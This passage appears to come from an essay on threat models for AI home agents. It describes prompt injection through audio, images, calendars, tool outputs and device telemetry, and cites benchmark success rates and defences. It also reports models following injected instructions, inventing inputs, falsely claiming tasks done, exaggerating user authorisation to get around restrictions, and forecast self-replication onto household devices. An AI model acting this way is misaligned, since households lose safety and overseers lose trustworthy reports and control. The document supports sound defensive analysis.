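In the paper's threat model, the recording reaches the model as data, for example when a user uploads it, a participant in an online meeting plays it, or an agent fetches it from a web page. Futurism instead illustrates the research with a video playing in the background that takes over a smart speaker. The attack targets models that process sound directly, so it wouldn't work as designed on the example home's assistant, which first turns speech into text and gives only the text to the language model. If the adults switched to an audio model running on their own hardware, they would probably choose one with published weights, which an attacker could also download. Running the model at home would then help their privacy but make this attack easier.

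Written text can get in through a camera, for instance if somebody holds up a note at the front door. The note is harmless if the camera only records it, but Gemini for Home already interprets camera images and can start automations from them. Researchers have hidden instructions for language models in images, so a threat model should include an arrow from the camera to the model wherever such a feature is on.

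### Supplying a plug-in or a tool

Plug-ins were a concern before home agents existed. *A Threat Model for Extensible Smart Home Gateways*, by Fulvio Corno and Luca Mannella (2022), covers home gateways that people extend with plug-ins. The paper is about conventional software, but the danger it addresses remains when a language model is added to the hub.

A plug-in that runs inside the hub's own program can usually do anything the hub can do. It can turn the lock, read the motion history and copy stored passwords without having to trick a model. One of the adults has to choose to install it, but an attacker can get around this by taking over a plug-in that people already use and sending out a malicious update.

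The supplier of an outside tool has less power. Suppose the hub's assistant uses a recipe service through MCP. The service can't command the lock, but it can return a recipe containing instructions aimed at the model, which puts its owner in much the same position as the stranger with the calendar invitation. Unlike the stranger, the owner also writes the tool's description, which the model reads when deciding whether to use the tool, and receives whatever the model sends with its request. If the injected text causes the model to include the family's calendar in its next query, the owner can tell from that query that the attack worked, without having to observe the house.

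### Joining the local network

The guest's laptop can contact everything on the same network. How much the guest can do with that access depends mainly on which devices and programs require a login. If the broker accepts messages from anyone, the laptop can publish a forged unlock command without involving the agent. If the broker requires a password and encrypts its traffic, the guest can see that devices are communicating but not much more. In either case, the Wi-Fi password doesn't give access to the adults' Google or Amazon accounts. Putting guests on a separate network would remove most of the remaining risk, as long as the router blocks traffic between the two networks.

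An attacker can join the home network without visiting the house, through a hacked device such as the example home's television or a cheap streaming box. That device has the same access as the guest's laptop. In 2025, a botnet (a network of hacked devices under common control) called Kimwolf included more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

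On 12 October 2026, Anthropic warned that small language models might soon spread across devices like these without human help. Such a model would find a vulnerable device, copy itself there and continue from the new device. Reuters' account, published in The Straits Times as *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, describes both experiments and a forecast, which support different conclusions.

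In the experiments, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (a measure of size) could do many of the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and stronger models completed it in simplified tests from which the researchers had removed some security obstacles. Cybernews reports that GLM-5.2 was the only one of the published-weight models Anthropic tested that did so.

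Anthropic also tested whether cheap hardware could run a model. A model with nine billion parameters ran on eight of the nine types of hardware tested, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*. Fifteen inexpensive Android TV boxes working together could run a relatively large model, though slowly.

Small models are forecast to be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, with small replicators that carry their own weights following soon after. Anthropic expects the spread to be slow, with the number of copies perhaps taking days to double, but hard to stop because there would be no central machine to switch off. As Gulf News notes, Anthropic hasn't demonstrated a model spreading by itself through real household devices. The experiments show that many of the parts needed for this already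 exist. The forecast date depends on the past trend continuing and on small models learning to combine steps that they can so far do only separately.

In the example home, the main consequence would be more attackers with the guest's level of access. A replicating model on the television would mainly need the television's processor and connection, and might never interact with the lock. But it could look for a broker that accepts commands without a password and, unlike an ordinary worm, could work out how to use an unfamiliar device. A password on the broker is a useful defence against both this model and a curious guest.

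### Holding a stolen credential

A credential is a secret, such as a password or a digital token, that a server accepts as proof of identity. An attacker who holds one can bypass the agent. A single credential can also give access to many devices. In the DJI Romo breach of February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal found that the token DJI had issued him for his own robot vacuum worked for thousands of others.

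The vacuums communicate with DJI's servers through MQTT, with a separate topic for each device. Drawing on The Verge's original reporting, Kumari explains in *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* that the servers checked that the token was valid but didn't properly restrict which topics its holder could subscribe to. The encryption worked throughout, but it only protected data in transit and didn't stop the servers from sending it to someone who shouldn't have had access.

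Azdoufal could view floor plans of strangers' homes and steer the robots, according to Sims in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices*. The total of more than 10,000 devices includes several thousand portable power stations on the same servers. Azdoufal did not need great expertise in network protocols, because an AI coding assistant worked out how the vacuum communicated with the servers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, reasonably points out that such tools let less skilled people find flaws of this kind.

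DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the flaw in an internal review in late January, before two independent researchers reported it, and that it has since fixed the flaw and found no evidence that anyone misused the data. Sims reports that Azdoufal identified further weaknesses, one serious enough that The Verge withheld the details. DJI also lists three security certifications for the vacuum. They are worth having, but an owner who relied on them would still have depended on a permission check on a server the owner didn't control.

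The owners of the other vacuums could have done nothing about the flaw. Strong passwords, a secure home network and a gateway in the home wouldn't have helped, because the commands came through the manufacturer's servers. If the example home's lock has its own cloud service, that service is a second route to the bolt and belongs on the data-flow diagram.

The damage from a stolen credential depends on its type. A thief with the password for the lock maker's app can open the door, whatever limits the adults have placed on the agent. Google's block on unlocking doors through Home MCP wouldn't help, because the thief wouldn't be using it. A login for an adult's Google account gives access to the calendar and every device linked to that account. An administrator's token for the hub is the worst to lose, because the holder can change the rules as well as operate the devices.

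An attacker can also start with a weaker capability and work up to a credential. In the phishing scenario that Nassi and colleagues describe, Gemini shows the victim a link to a fake website that asks for a password. They argue that people would trust such a link more from Google's assistant than in a text message. If the victim entered the password, an attacker who started with only an email address could log in as the victim, and fixing the original injection wouldn't lock the attacker out.

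### Touching a device

Somebody in the hall can turn the bolt by hand or press the buttons on the boiler. These actions send no command through the gateway, so the gateway can't stop them. At most, the lock reports the movement afterwards. The child and the guest both have this access all day, and a threat model shouldn't require software to prevent it, because software can't.

Physical access matters more for software security when its effects last after the attacker leaves. Many devices have a reset button that erases the owner's settings and lets anyone nearby connect the device to a new account. The computer in the cupboard is an even better target because it stores credentials for the other devices. If its storage isn't encrypted, a visitor who copies it gets all of those credentials. From outside the house, an attacker can usually touch only a doorbell, a keypad or an outdoor camera,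 so it is worth checking what secrets those devices store.

### Living in the home

A resident with a valid account can use that access to harm another resident without attacking anything in the usual sense. If one adult opens the camera feed every evening to see when the other comes home, the hub records a normal login from a familiar phone. The adult may even be entitled to view the feed. A check on device commands won't detect the harm, because there has been no unauthorised actuation.

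When a partner moves out, they normally lose the right to operate the home, but their access remains until somebody removes it. Deleting their account on the hub is an obvious start, but they may also know a shared password, have a tablet that is still logged in, or have connected an outside agent to the hub while they were an administrator. Any of these could still give them access after they move out.

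This is even harder if the person who left set everything up. The lock maker's records may list them as the owner and the remaining resident as an invited user. The software would then accept commands from the wrong person, and the remaining resident might have to reset each device by hand and register it again.

A former partner who has lost all of these routes still knows the email address, the family's routines and which devices the assistant controls, and the calendar probably still treats them as a known sender. Nassi and colleagues include such an attacker, a former friend turned enemy who opens the victim's windows to get in and steal.

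### What published threat models leave out

Some common exclusions suit a home well. The robot threat model of Nagaraja and colleagues excludes attackers with the resources of a state and tampering with model training, and a family can't do much about either. It also excludes physical destruction, which is reasonable if the household remembers that a burglar can still break a window however secure the agent is. The agent adds a way to open the window quietly, from a distance, and perhaps in many homes at once.

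Their assumption that attackers start without privileged access to the computers is harder to apply to a home. It makes sense for a robot whose operator controls who can reach the equipment. In a household, it would exclude possible attackers such as another adult who lives there or a partner who recently moved out, both of whom may have administrator accounts.

A threat model needs to cover what such attackers can do as well as who they are. Nassi and colleagues list a spouse and a boss among the likely adversaries, but they give every adversary only the ability to send something to an email address. This is right for testing a calendar attack, but it understates the danger from a spouse, who may know the phone's passcode and can pick up the phone while its owner is asleep.

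Liu and colleagues assume that the system can trust only the user's voice and that threats come from other sounds. Their proposed defence separates overlapping sounds and checks whether they come from a consistent speaker. It detected up to 96% of attacks, but raised more false alarms when many people were talking, as is common in a kitchen. It deliberately keeps no record of whose voice is whose, because several people may use a device and attackers can imitate a recorded voice. This is sensible on a personal phone, but in the example home the defence would not flag a child who asks the assistant to unlock the door, since the child is a single, consistent speaker with nobody talking over them.

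## How far to trust the model's plan

At 11 p.m. the adult says "Make the house ready for the night", and the model returns a five-step plan. Four steps are sensible, but the fifth is "unlock the front door". How the gateway should handle that step depends on what the threat model assumes about the language model. It could assume that the language model is reliable, that it is honest but attackers can mislead it, or, most strictly, that it may propose anything.

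### Three assumptions about the model

Threat models seldom state outright that the model is reliable, but a designer who lets a home run every command the model issues is assuming that it is. This gives the plan the adult's authority. If the plan includes unlocking the door, the designer assumes the adult wanted that, and only has to confirm that the adult really spoke and protect the command on its way to the lock. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come fairly close to this assumption in *What Guides the Agent?*, where they list the agent and the user among the "trusted components" that an attacker can't modify directly.

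Their full position is more cautious. They consider the agent "honest but vulnerable", in that it doesn't set out to defy the user but may mistake planted text for an instruction. The unlock step is then suspicious only if an outsider's text led to it. Their tool, AttnLocate, finds the passage that guided a tool call by using the model's attention, the internal weights that indicate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. It then checks whether the supplier of that passage has enough authority for the action. It allows an unlock step that came from the adult's own words but blocks one that came from a calendar entry.

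In tests, AttnLocate caught 93.4% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones, a rate that would block about one in 15 of a household's legitimate commands. The tool also needs access to the model's internals, so an owner could use it with a model on their own hardware, but not with a company's cloud model unless the company built it in. AttnLocate flags a step only if an outside passage guided it, so it would miss an unlock step that the model simply got wrong.

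*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* makes the strictest assumption, that the agent "may attempt arbitrary actions", whatever the cause. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, similarly treat a robot's language model as an "untrusted proposal generator". On this view, the unlock step isn't evidence that anyone wants the door open. The gateway needs evidence from a source the model can't write to, such as a button the adult pressed.

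Chepuri and Srivastava get their evidence from a signed mission, a structured list of permitted actions, objects, places and times that a human operator approves. An ordinary program compares each proposed action with the list. In 240 trials, the two models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Qwen2.5 7B, followed an injected change of mission 109 times, and the program rejected all 109 resulting actions. Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because they count an action as unauthorised when it falls outside the signed mission, which is exactly what the program checks.

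### The argument for treating every plan as a proposal

The case for the strictest assumption has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model reads content from strangers.
2. It cannot reliably separate instructions from data.
3. Its output moves physical things.
4. Therefore something other than the model must decide whether a device moves.

Any assistant that fetches email, web pages or a calendar that accepts invitations reads content from strangers, as in the attack on Gemini. A household can make this premise false more easily than the others by giving the assistant only the adults' words and a list of devices. The assistant would then read very little that a stranger wrote, but the adults could no longer ask it about tomorrow's appointments. They would still have to consider other voices in the room and whatever the devices report about themselves.

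How reliably training keeps the model to the adult's instructions has to be measured, and the rates have changed a lot in a year. But the model also has to judge information that isn't an instruction. Chepuri and Srivastava describe a hospital robot whose camera reads a notice saying that one nursing station has closed and that packages should go to another. The first part of the notice is a factual claim and the second is an instruction, and the notice might be genuine, malicious or out of date.

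A calendar entry in the example home might say that the cleaner arrives at eight and has no key. The entry contains no instructions, but a helpful model could well plan to unlock the door at eight. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly might do the same, because it is supposed to use data when it plans. The argument should therefore rest on a slightly different premise, that the model can't reliably tell whose information should be allowed to change which actions.

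Nagaraja and colleagues point out that an injection that would only produce misleading text in a chatbot can contribute to a collision when the model directs a robot. Injections can have physical effects in homes too, but their severity varies. A lamp that comes on at the wrong time is a nuisance. Google's Home MCP doesn't let outside agents unlock doors, so an injected plan can't unlock one by that route. The risk has to be checked for each device and each route.

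The conclusion follows from the three premises only if there is also a checker that catches mistakes the model misses without blocking too many legitimate commands. A malicious calendar entry that misleads the model might also mislead a second language model that reads it. It would not mislead a program that looks only for the adult's own order to unlock the door, because that program never reads the calendar.

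Anthropic accepts a version of this conclusion for its own products. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report published with the model) describes two additional layers of protection. Probes check the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and a separate classifier can block dangerous tool calls that the model makes. Both layers can make mistakes, as the model can.

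### How well current models resist injection

One argument for trusting the plan is that prompt injection now fails almost every time against the best models. In 2025, a single strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With ten attempts, the rate rose to 33.6%. In September 2026, Anthropic reported success rates against Fable 5.1 of 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for 15. The tests differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

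The newer Gray Swan benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which the firm selected from public competitions because they worked on several models. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in scenarios where the agent operated a screen as a person would. In the tool-use scenarios, which are closest to a home agent's work, the success rate after 15 attempts was 0.0%. In a separate test of browser agents with all safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of 110 environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reported no successful attacks on an earlier model across 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test.

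For a home that runs one of these models, this objection greatly weakens the claim that the model can't separate instructions from data. But it doesn't refute the argument, for several reasons.

The home may be running a different model. On the same benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and in between 24% and 53% of cases against most of the others. In July, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attacks in the chat itself rarely worked against GPT-5.6, but attacks through tools and outside content worked more often. Attacks through tools and outside content are the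 greater threat to a home.

Home assistants also need quick, cheap models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Anthropic's small model, Haiku 5.5, largely matched the company's frontier models against adaptive attackers but was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. None of these tests used the versions of Alexa+ or Gemini for Home that customers get.

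The chosen model also does not always answer the request itself. When Anthropic's filters for dangerous cyber or biological content flag a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. In one coding test, the older Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded against 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled, and against none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. Requests about a thermostat would probably trigger those filters much less often than requests about code, but a company can still change which model handles a request without the household knowing.

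Some attackers also adapt. The attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Gray Swan also built an automated attacker, trained it on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Without the probes, 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, with at least one success in 38 of the 40 scenarios. With the probes on, the rate fell to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. Once again, all the successes without probes were against the older model that stood in for Fable 5.1. With Opus 5, some of the attacks succeeded against the model itself, and the overall rate without probes was 90.93%.

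Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk being detected if they keep trying. The point about detection is sound, but the one about knowing the target is weaker for a mass-market home assistant, since an attacker can buy the same speaker and practise on it at home for as long as they like.

No attack succeeded in the 110 browser environments, but some situations that agents meet could still be vulnerable. If the environments were a random sample of those situations, the true share of vulnerable ones could be as high as 2.7%, at the 95% confidence level.

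### Why a low rate per attempt still matters

An attacker who can send one invitation can send many. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and if the attempts are independent (the result of one doesn't change the odds of another), the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Anthropic's rounded figure of 0.1% for Fable 5.1 comes from five successes in 7,124 runs, or about 0.07%. Suppose an attacker sends 100 invitations to one home that uses this model, and the model reads them one at a time. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9993¹⁰⁰, or 6.8%. Most households would notice 100 strange invitations. But the attacker could send one invitation to each of 1,000 homes, and no household would see anything unusual. The probability that at least one home's window opens is 1 − 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 50%. With 10,000 homes, it is 99.9%.

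The independence assumption is doubtful. The table checks it by comparing the formula's results with testers' published measurements. The Opus 4.6 row uses VentureBeat's report of a February 2026 test in which the agent operated a screen without safeguards.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Testers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
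| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula is accurate only when successes are rare and attempts are few, because *p* is an average over targets that differ in vulnerability. If attacks always succeeded in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine, the success rate would be 10% after one attempt and still 10% after a thousand. The formula therefore overstates what an attacker gains by repeatedly trying the same home, and the 6.8% is best read as an upper estimate.

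The independence assumption also fails across homes, because homes with the same assistant share a model and most of its settings. An invitation that works in one will probably work in many others. The average is still 0.7 windows opened for every 1,000 homes, since it doesn't depend on independence. But the successes might be clustered, with long periods of none and then one invitation that opens hundreds of windows in an evening.

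The 0.07% may also be too high for a home agent that only uses tools, because most of the successes came from agents operating a screen. It is too low for other models. For example, Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts implies an average of at least 0.6% per attempt, or six homes in every 1,000.

### Plans that are wrong without an attacker

A model that ignored every injected instruction would still sometimes produce a bad plan. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* also covers this case, since an agent that misunderstands its task can attempt an action nobody wanted.

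**Invented functions.** The model may call a function that doesn't exist, such as "air the bedroom". This is usually harmless because the hub has nothing to run, although the model may tell the adult that the bedroom has been aired. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, still invents inputs and falsely claims to have finished tasks, but less often than earlier models. An invented value for a real function, such as a temperature nobody mentioned, is harder to spot because the command looks normal.

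The model can confuse units. If an adult asks for 72 degrees, meaning Fahrenheit, and the model sends 72 to a thermostat that uses Celsius, a simple limit on the thermostat would stop it. But limits only catch values that are clearly unreasonable. A window can reasonably open by 10% or by 10 centimetres, so a limit wouldn't catch the mistake if the model chose the wrong unit.

**Misunderstood requests.** Suppose the adult had said, "Make the house ready for the night, my sister's getting in late." A model might reasonably add "unlock the front door" to the plan. The adult, who gave the sister a key last year, meant only that the hall light should stay on. A gateway designed to treat the model as reliable would leave the door unlocked all night. So would one designed for an honest model that attackers can mislead, since no stranger's text was involved. Only a gateway that requires separate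 evidence of the adult's wish would ask first.

A model can also overstate what the user has allowed. In its internal use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that in less than 0.01% of monitored outputs the model got around a restriction to do what the user had asked, sometimes by exaggerating the user's authorisation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that newer model as much less likely than other recent ones to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. Even so, a gateway should never rely on the model's report that the adult has confirmed something, and must receive the confirmation directly.

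These mistakes support the same conclusion without the premises about strangers and instructions. Because the model is sometimes wrong, the conclusion holds for any device where a mistake would matter, even if prompt injection were completely solved. A filter for injected text would not protect a household from these mistakes, because they involve no injected text.

### What the strictest assumption costs

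If a gateway treats the whole plan as untrusted, it can't rely on the plan to determine what the adult wants. Every other way of determining this has drawbacks.

The adult could approve a detailed list of actions in advance, like the signed mission. For the night routine, it might permit locking the front door, closing the window and turning down the boiler between 11 and 11.15 p.m. The unlock step isn't on the list, so the gateway refuses it. But an adult who writes out every step hardly needs a model to plan them. A looser list, such as "anything to do with doors, windows and heating", keeps the model useful but allows the unlock step. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that a signature can't prevent misuse of an overly broad mission or show that the mission was written correctly.

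Software could instead turn the adult's spoken request into precise rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* includes a tool that translates plain language into formal policy, but its guarantee depends on the policy matching what the user intended. If a language model does the translating, it can misunderstand the remark about the sister just as the planner did. Translation still helps somewhat, because it can happen before the system reads any outside content, and the adult can check a short rule more easily than a long plan, though they would have to do so at 11 p.m. on the way to bed.

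Strictness also blocks changes the household would have welcomed. If the notice in the hospital was genuine, a robot bound to its signed mission would take the medicine to a closed station or stop in the corridor. If the cleaner really is coming at eight without a key, the gateway will not let the cleaner in until somebody answers the phone.

Chepuri and Srivastava reduce this burden by setting the rule for each part of a command separately. For example, only the operator can decide where the robot delivers, while trusted sensors can update its current position. A home could similarly require the adult's own order to name the door and say whether to lock or unlock it, but let the model choose how bright the hall light should be. Most of what people ask of a home assistant concerns lights, music and small changes in temperature, where a wrong guess does little harm and the plan can run as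 it is. The adults would then have to state their wishes separately for only a few commands, such as unlocking the door, opening the window or turning off the boiler in winter.

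## How far to trust telemetry and other sensed input

Many of a household's orders are standing rules, and most useful standing rules depend on sensor readings. The adults might want the door to unlock in a fire, the heating to go down when everyone has left, and the window to close when it rains. A gateway can apply such rules without trusting the model's plan, but it can detect fire or rain only through messages from devices.

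A home agent uses telemetry as evidence about the world, and that evidence may be false. Telemetry is also text in the model's prompt, and the model may take it for an instruction. A temperature reading of 21 can be wrong but is too short to contain an instruction, while a device's name can contain one without making any claim about the house. A defence against one problem may therefore do nothing about the other.

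### Telemetry as text in the prompt

The model receives the device list as plain text. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) gives an example prompt in which one entry is a bedroom light at brightness 65 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the user's request comes at the end. Home Assistant adds the results of tool calls to the same conversation.

Most of this text comes from the owner or a manufacturer, but strangers can write some of it. A television may report the title of the video it is playing, which the uploader chose. A guest's phone may send its name to the network. If the hub passes such fields to the model, a stranger can get a sentence into the prompt without sending an invitation. This is indirect prompt injection, which *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) calls observation injection when the target is a robot.

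The most detailed experiments come from IT operations, where companies use agents to read system logs and repair faults. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, attacked such agents using only their access to a public website. They sent the site faulty requests because error logs often record part of what a visitor types. Their text gave a false but plausible explanation for the errors and recommended a harmful repair, such as reverting to an old software version with known security holes. Agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 adopted the attacker's repair in 90% of 180 trials.

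The researchers then tried ten standard injection phrases in the setting where their own attack had worked best. None succeeded, and in 53.6% of the runs the agent recognised the text as malicious. Both models are old, and current ones may be harder to fool. Still, the contrast supports the earlier point about the cleaner's calendar entry, that a model can refuse instructions in its data and still treat false statements there as true. In the example home, the false statement might be a fault message reporting that the lock has jammed and needs to be opened and closed again.

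Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence. Before deploying an agent, they sent a marker word through every input they could find and noted where it appeared in the logs. Their software then replaced those fields with neutral labels, such as "User#12", before the agent read them. No attack succeeded against it. The method suits IT operations because an agent rarely needs to know what a stranger typed to fix a server. A home could do the same with the names of guests' phones, but not with every field. If an adult asks what is on television, for example, the agent has to read the title to answer.

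When the model needs the text, the hub can at least mark it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes separating the fields in each log entry that the cloud provider generates from those that a client supplies, then limiting the length of the client's fields and labelling them as data. A hub could similarly separate a message's arrival time from its free text. Marking the text is a weaker defence than removing it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested several such measures on a small model, GPT-4o mini, that read security logs. The average success rate of injections fell from 26.6% with a simple prompt to 11.8% with the strictest defence. In one task, a successful injection made the model recommend no action on a confirmed attack.

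Sensed input can act as both evidence and instruction when software turns raw readings into sentences. *AegisAgent* (2025) considers models that work out what a person is doing from motion-sensor data, and identifies three places to attack: the sensor signal, the written description that software makes from it, and the final prompt. Tampering with the signal produces false evidence, while tampering with the description can also insert an instruction.

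### Authentic, intact, fresh and true

If the motion sensor in the hall reports movement at 11.04 p.m., the gateway would ideally establish four things about the report before relying on it.

| Property | What it means here | What can establish it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | The hall sensor sent the report | A signature made with a key that only the sensor holds | A program on the guest's laptop sends it |
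| Intact | Nobody altered it on the way | The same signature | "No movement" becomes "movement" |
| Fresh | It describes the hall now | A time or counter that the signature covers | The broker delivers a report from this morning |
| True | Somebody is moving in the hall | Nothing in the message | A curtain stirs above a warm radiator |

A signature protects a reading only from the moment the sensor produces it, so a correctly signed reading can be false. For example, many motion sensors react to moving patches of warmth, and a curtain above a radiator can produce one. The sensor signs its report as usual, and the report passes every cryptographic check. An attacker can also deliberately interfere before the sensor produces a reading, such as by blowing smoke at a smoke alarm or holding a warm hand around a thermometer. Sound at the right frequency can make some motion-sensing chips register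 movement that isn't happening.

How recent a reading must be depends on what it measures. A room temperature from ten minutes ago is usually good enough to control a boiler, but a ten-minute-old report that somebody is home is a poor reason to leave the door unlocked.

A reading can also be accurate without supporting the conclusion drawn from it. Home automation systems often use the location of people's phones to determine who is home. If someone goes out and leaves their phone behind, the system correctly locates the phone at home, but a rule based on that location will wrongly treat its owner as home.

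### A false alarm that opens the door

Suppose the adults in the example home add a smoke alarm and decide that the front door should unlock in a fire, so that everybody can get out and the fire brigade can get in. They enter this in the hub as "if the smoke alarm reports smoke, allow the front door to unlock". A burglar who makes the alarm report smoke at 3 a.m. would then meet the condition for unlocking the door, even though there is no fire.

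1. The report reaches the hub in the correct format, from what appears to be the alarm.
2. The agent reads it and plans to switch on the lights, wake the adults and unlock the front door. With smoke in the house, this is a good plan.
3. The gateway doesn't trust the model, so it ignores the plan's reasoning and looks up the rule. The rule allows unlocking while the alarm reports smoke, and the alarm is reporting smoke.
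4. The bolt opens.

The model made no mistake and followed no injected instruction, and the gateway applied its rule correctly. Unlocking the door was still unauthorised, because the adults had ordered it to unlock in a fire and there was no fire. The rule they wrote could refer only to a sensor reading, not to whether there was actually a fire.

*Evasion Attacks and Defenses on Smart Home Physical Event Verification* (Ozmen, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to fake such a report remotely. The attacker can steal a device's credentials and run a program that imitates the device, or get a malicious app onto the hub. In one of the paper's examples, a patio door unlocks whenever a certain light comes on, presumably because that means somebody has arrived home. An attacker who can fake a message from the light can therefore open the door without being able to command the lock. A rule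 that unlocks the door when an adult's phone comes home has the same weakness.

They also consider the reverse attack, masking, in which an alarm sounds during a fire but the attacker stops its report from reaching the hub, so the door stays locked.

If the rule is "unlock when R", where R is some reading, a correct gateway will permit unlocking every time it receives R. Anyone who can produce R can therefore obtain that permission, and the agent, acting sensibly, will use it. The rule can't be more trustworthy than the reading, so a threat model's list of who could open the front door has to include everyone who could fake the alarm.

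When a rule has more than one condition, the way it combines them determines what an attacker must do to satisfy it. If either of two readings is enough, the attacker can fake whichever is easier, but if the rule requires both, the attacker has to fake both. If the rule requires a reading and an adult's order, an attacker who fakes the reading still needs the order.

Telemetry is therefore safer as a reason to refuse a command than as a reason to carry one out. Under the rule "don't open the window while it is raining, even if an adult asks", a false report of rain keeps the window shut when an adult wants air, and a false report of dry weather lets the adult open it and wet the carpet. Neither report lets a stranger open the window, because that still requires an adult's order. Refusing an urgent command can also do harm, but most commands in a home are not urgent.

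A sensor can also become more important to security even though the sensor itself hasn't changed. The light in Ozmen and colleagues' example could do little damage when it was bought, but it became part of the patio door's security once somebody wrote the rule. A household should rate each sensor by the most dangerous device its readings can affect.

### Checking one sensor against another

One remedy is to require confirmation from a second kind of sensor. A fire produces heat as well as smoke, so the gateway could wait until a heat sensor has also triggered before it unlocks the door.

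Suppose each of two sensors gives a false report on one night in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same night only once in a million nights. If a shared cause, such as a fault in the hub or a thief logging in to the account that manages them, makes both wrong on one night in 10,000, joint errors are at least a hundred times more frequent. A second sensor from the same maker, on the same account and broker, therefore protects well against a failed part but poorly against a thief who has the password.

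Requiring both sensors to agree also makes real fires easier to miss. If each sensor detects 95% of fires and their misses are independent, both will detect a given fire only about 90% of the time. A smouldering sofa can fill a room with smoke well before it warms a heat sensor on the far side.

*Haunted house* (2022) tested the method on 22 types of event, recorded over two weeks in an office with 48 sensors. Very few homes have that many sensors. For 15 of the 22 types, the system could detect more than 99.9% of faked events without any false alarms. It could detect most suppressed events without false alarms for only 11 types. An attacker who waited for a favourable moment could still fake a few kinds of event, though the wait was often long.

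Ozmen and colleagues looked for those favourable moments in two existing verification systems, which they installed in a studio flat and a patient room. Both systems learn which sensor readings normally change when a device operates. The researchers found three weaknesses:

- A television gives off light and sound. When it comes on, an attacker can fake a message that a lamp has come on too, and the light sensor will seem to confirm it.
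- An oven warms a room and an air conditioner cools it. If both are running, the thermometer may show no change, and the attacker can hide the fact that the oven is on.
- A computer monitor and a lamp may look identical to a light sensor, so an attacker can pass one off as the other.

Of the learned patterns, 71% were vulnerable to such attacks. Extra software checks stopped 64% of the attacks on one system and 40% on the other. Moving two sensors in each of the two rooms stopped the rest. This is a small change, but it requires working out where to put the sensors.

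Both verification systems assume that the attacker hasn't taken over the checking sensors. Ozmen and colleagues accept that an attacker who can fake every event and every reading will always succeed. *Haunted house* considers an attacker who alters live sensor data. It finds that a single classifier is vulnerable and proposes combining evidence from several sensors in a way that tolerates some false readings.

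These systems only check whether a device did what it reported. In the smoke case, a microphone in the hall could check whether the alarm is sounding. That would expose a program imitating the alarm from another country, but not a guest who had set it off with a cigarette, because the alarm really would be sounding.

### Plausibility limits and safe defaults

A plausibility limit rejects readings that can't be right, or that change faster than they should. Researchers have used electromagnetic waves to make a temperature sensor display −1,409°F, which is far below absolute zero, so even a crude limit would have caught it. But an attacker who wanted the boiler to start would choose a reading such as 12°C, which the limit would accept. Limits also help little with a smoke alarm that reports only yes or no, since both readings are plausible at any time.

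Limits can also reject accurate readings. The US weather agency NOAA once found that its software had excluded genuine temperature readings from Alaska because an automatic check had mistaken them for errors. In a home, a strict limit is most likely to reject the readings that matter most in an emergency. For example, a reading that rises 40 degrees in a few minutes could come from a broken thermometer or from a fire.

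A safe default is what a device does when its readings are missing, out of date or contradictory. For most devices in the example home, the default is easy to choose. The window stays where it is, and the boiler keeps the pipes from freezing. The lock is harder, because a locked door keeps out rescuers as well as burglars.

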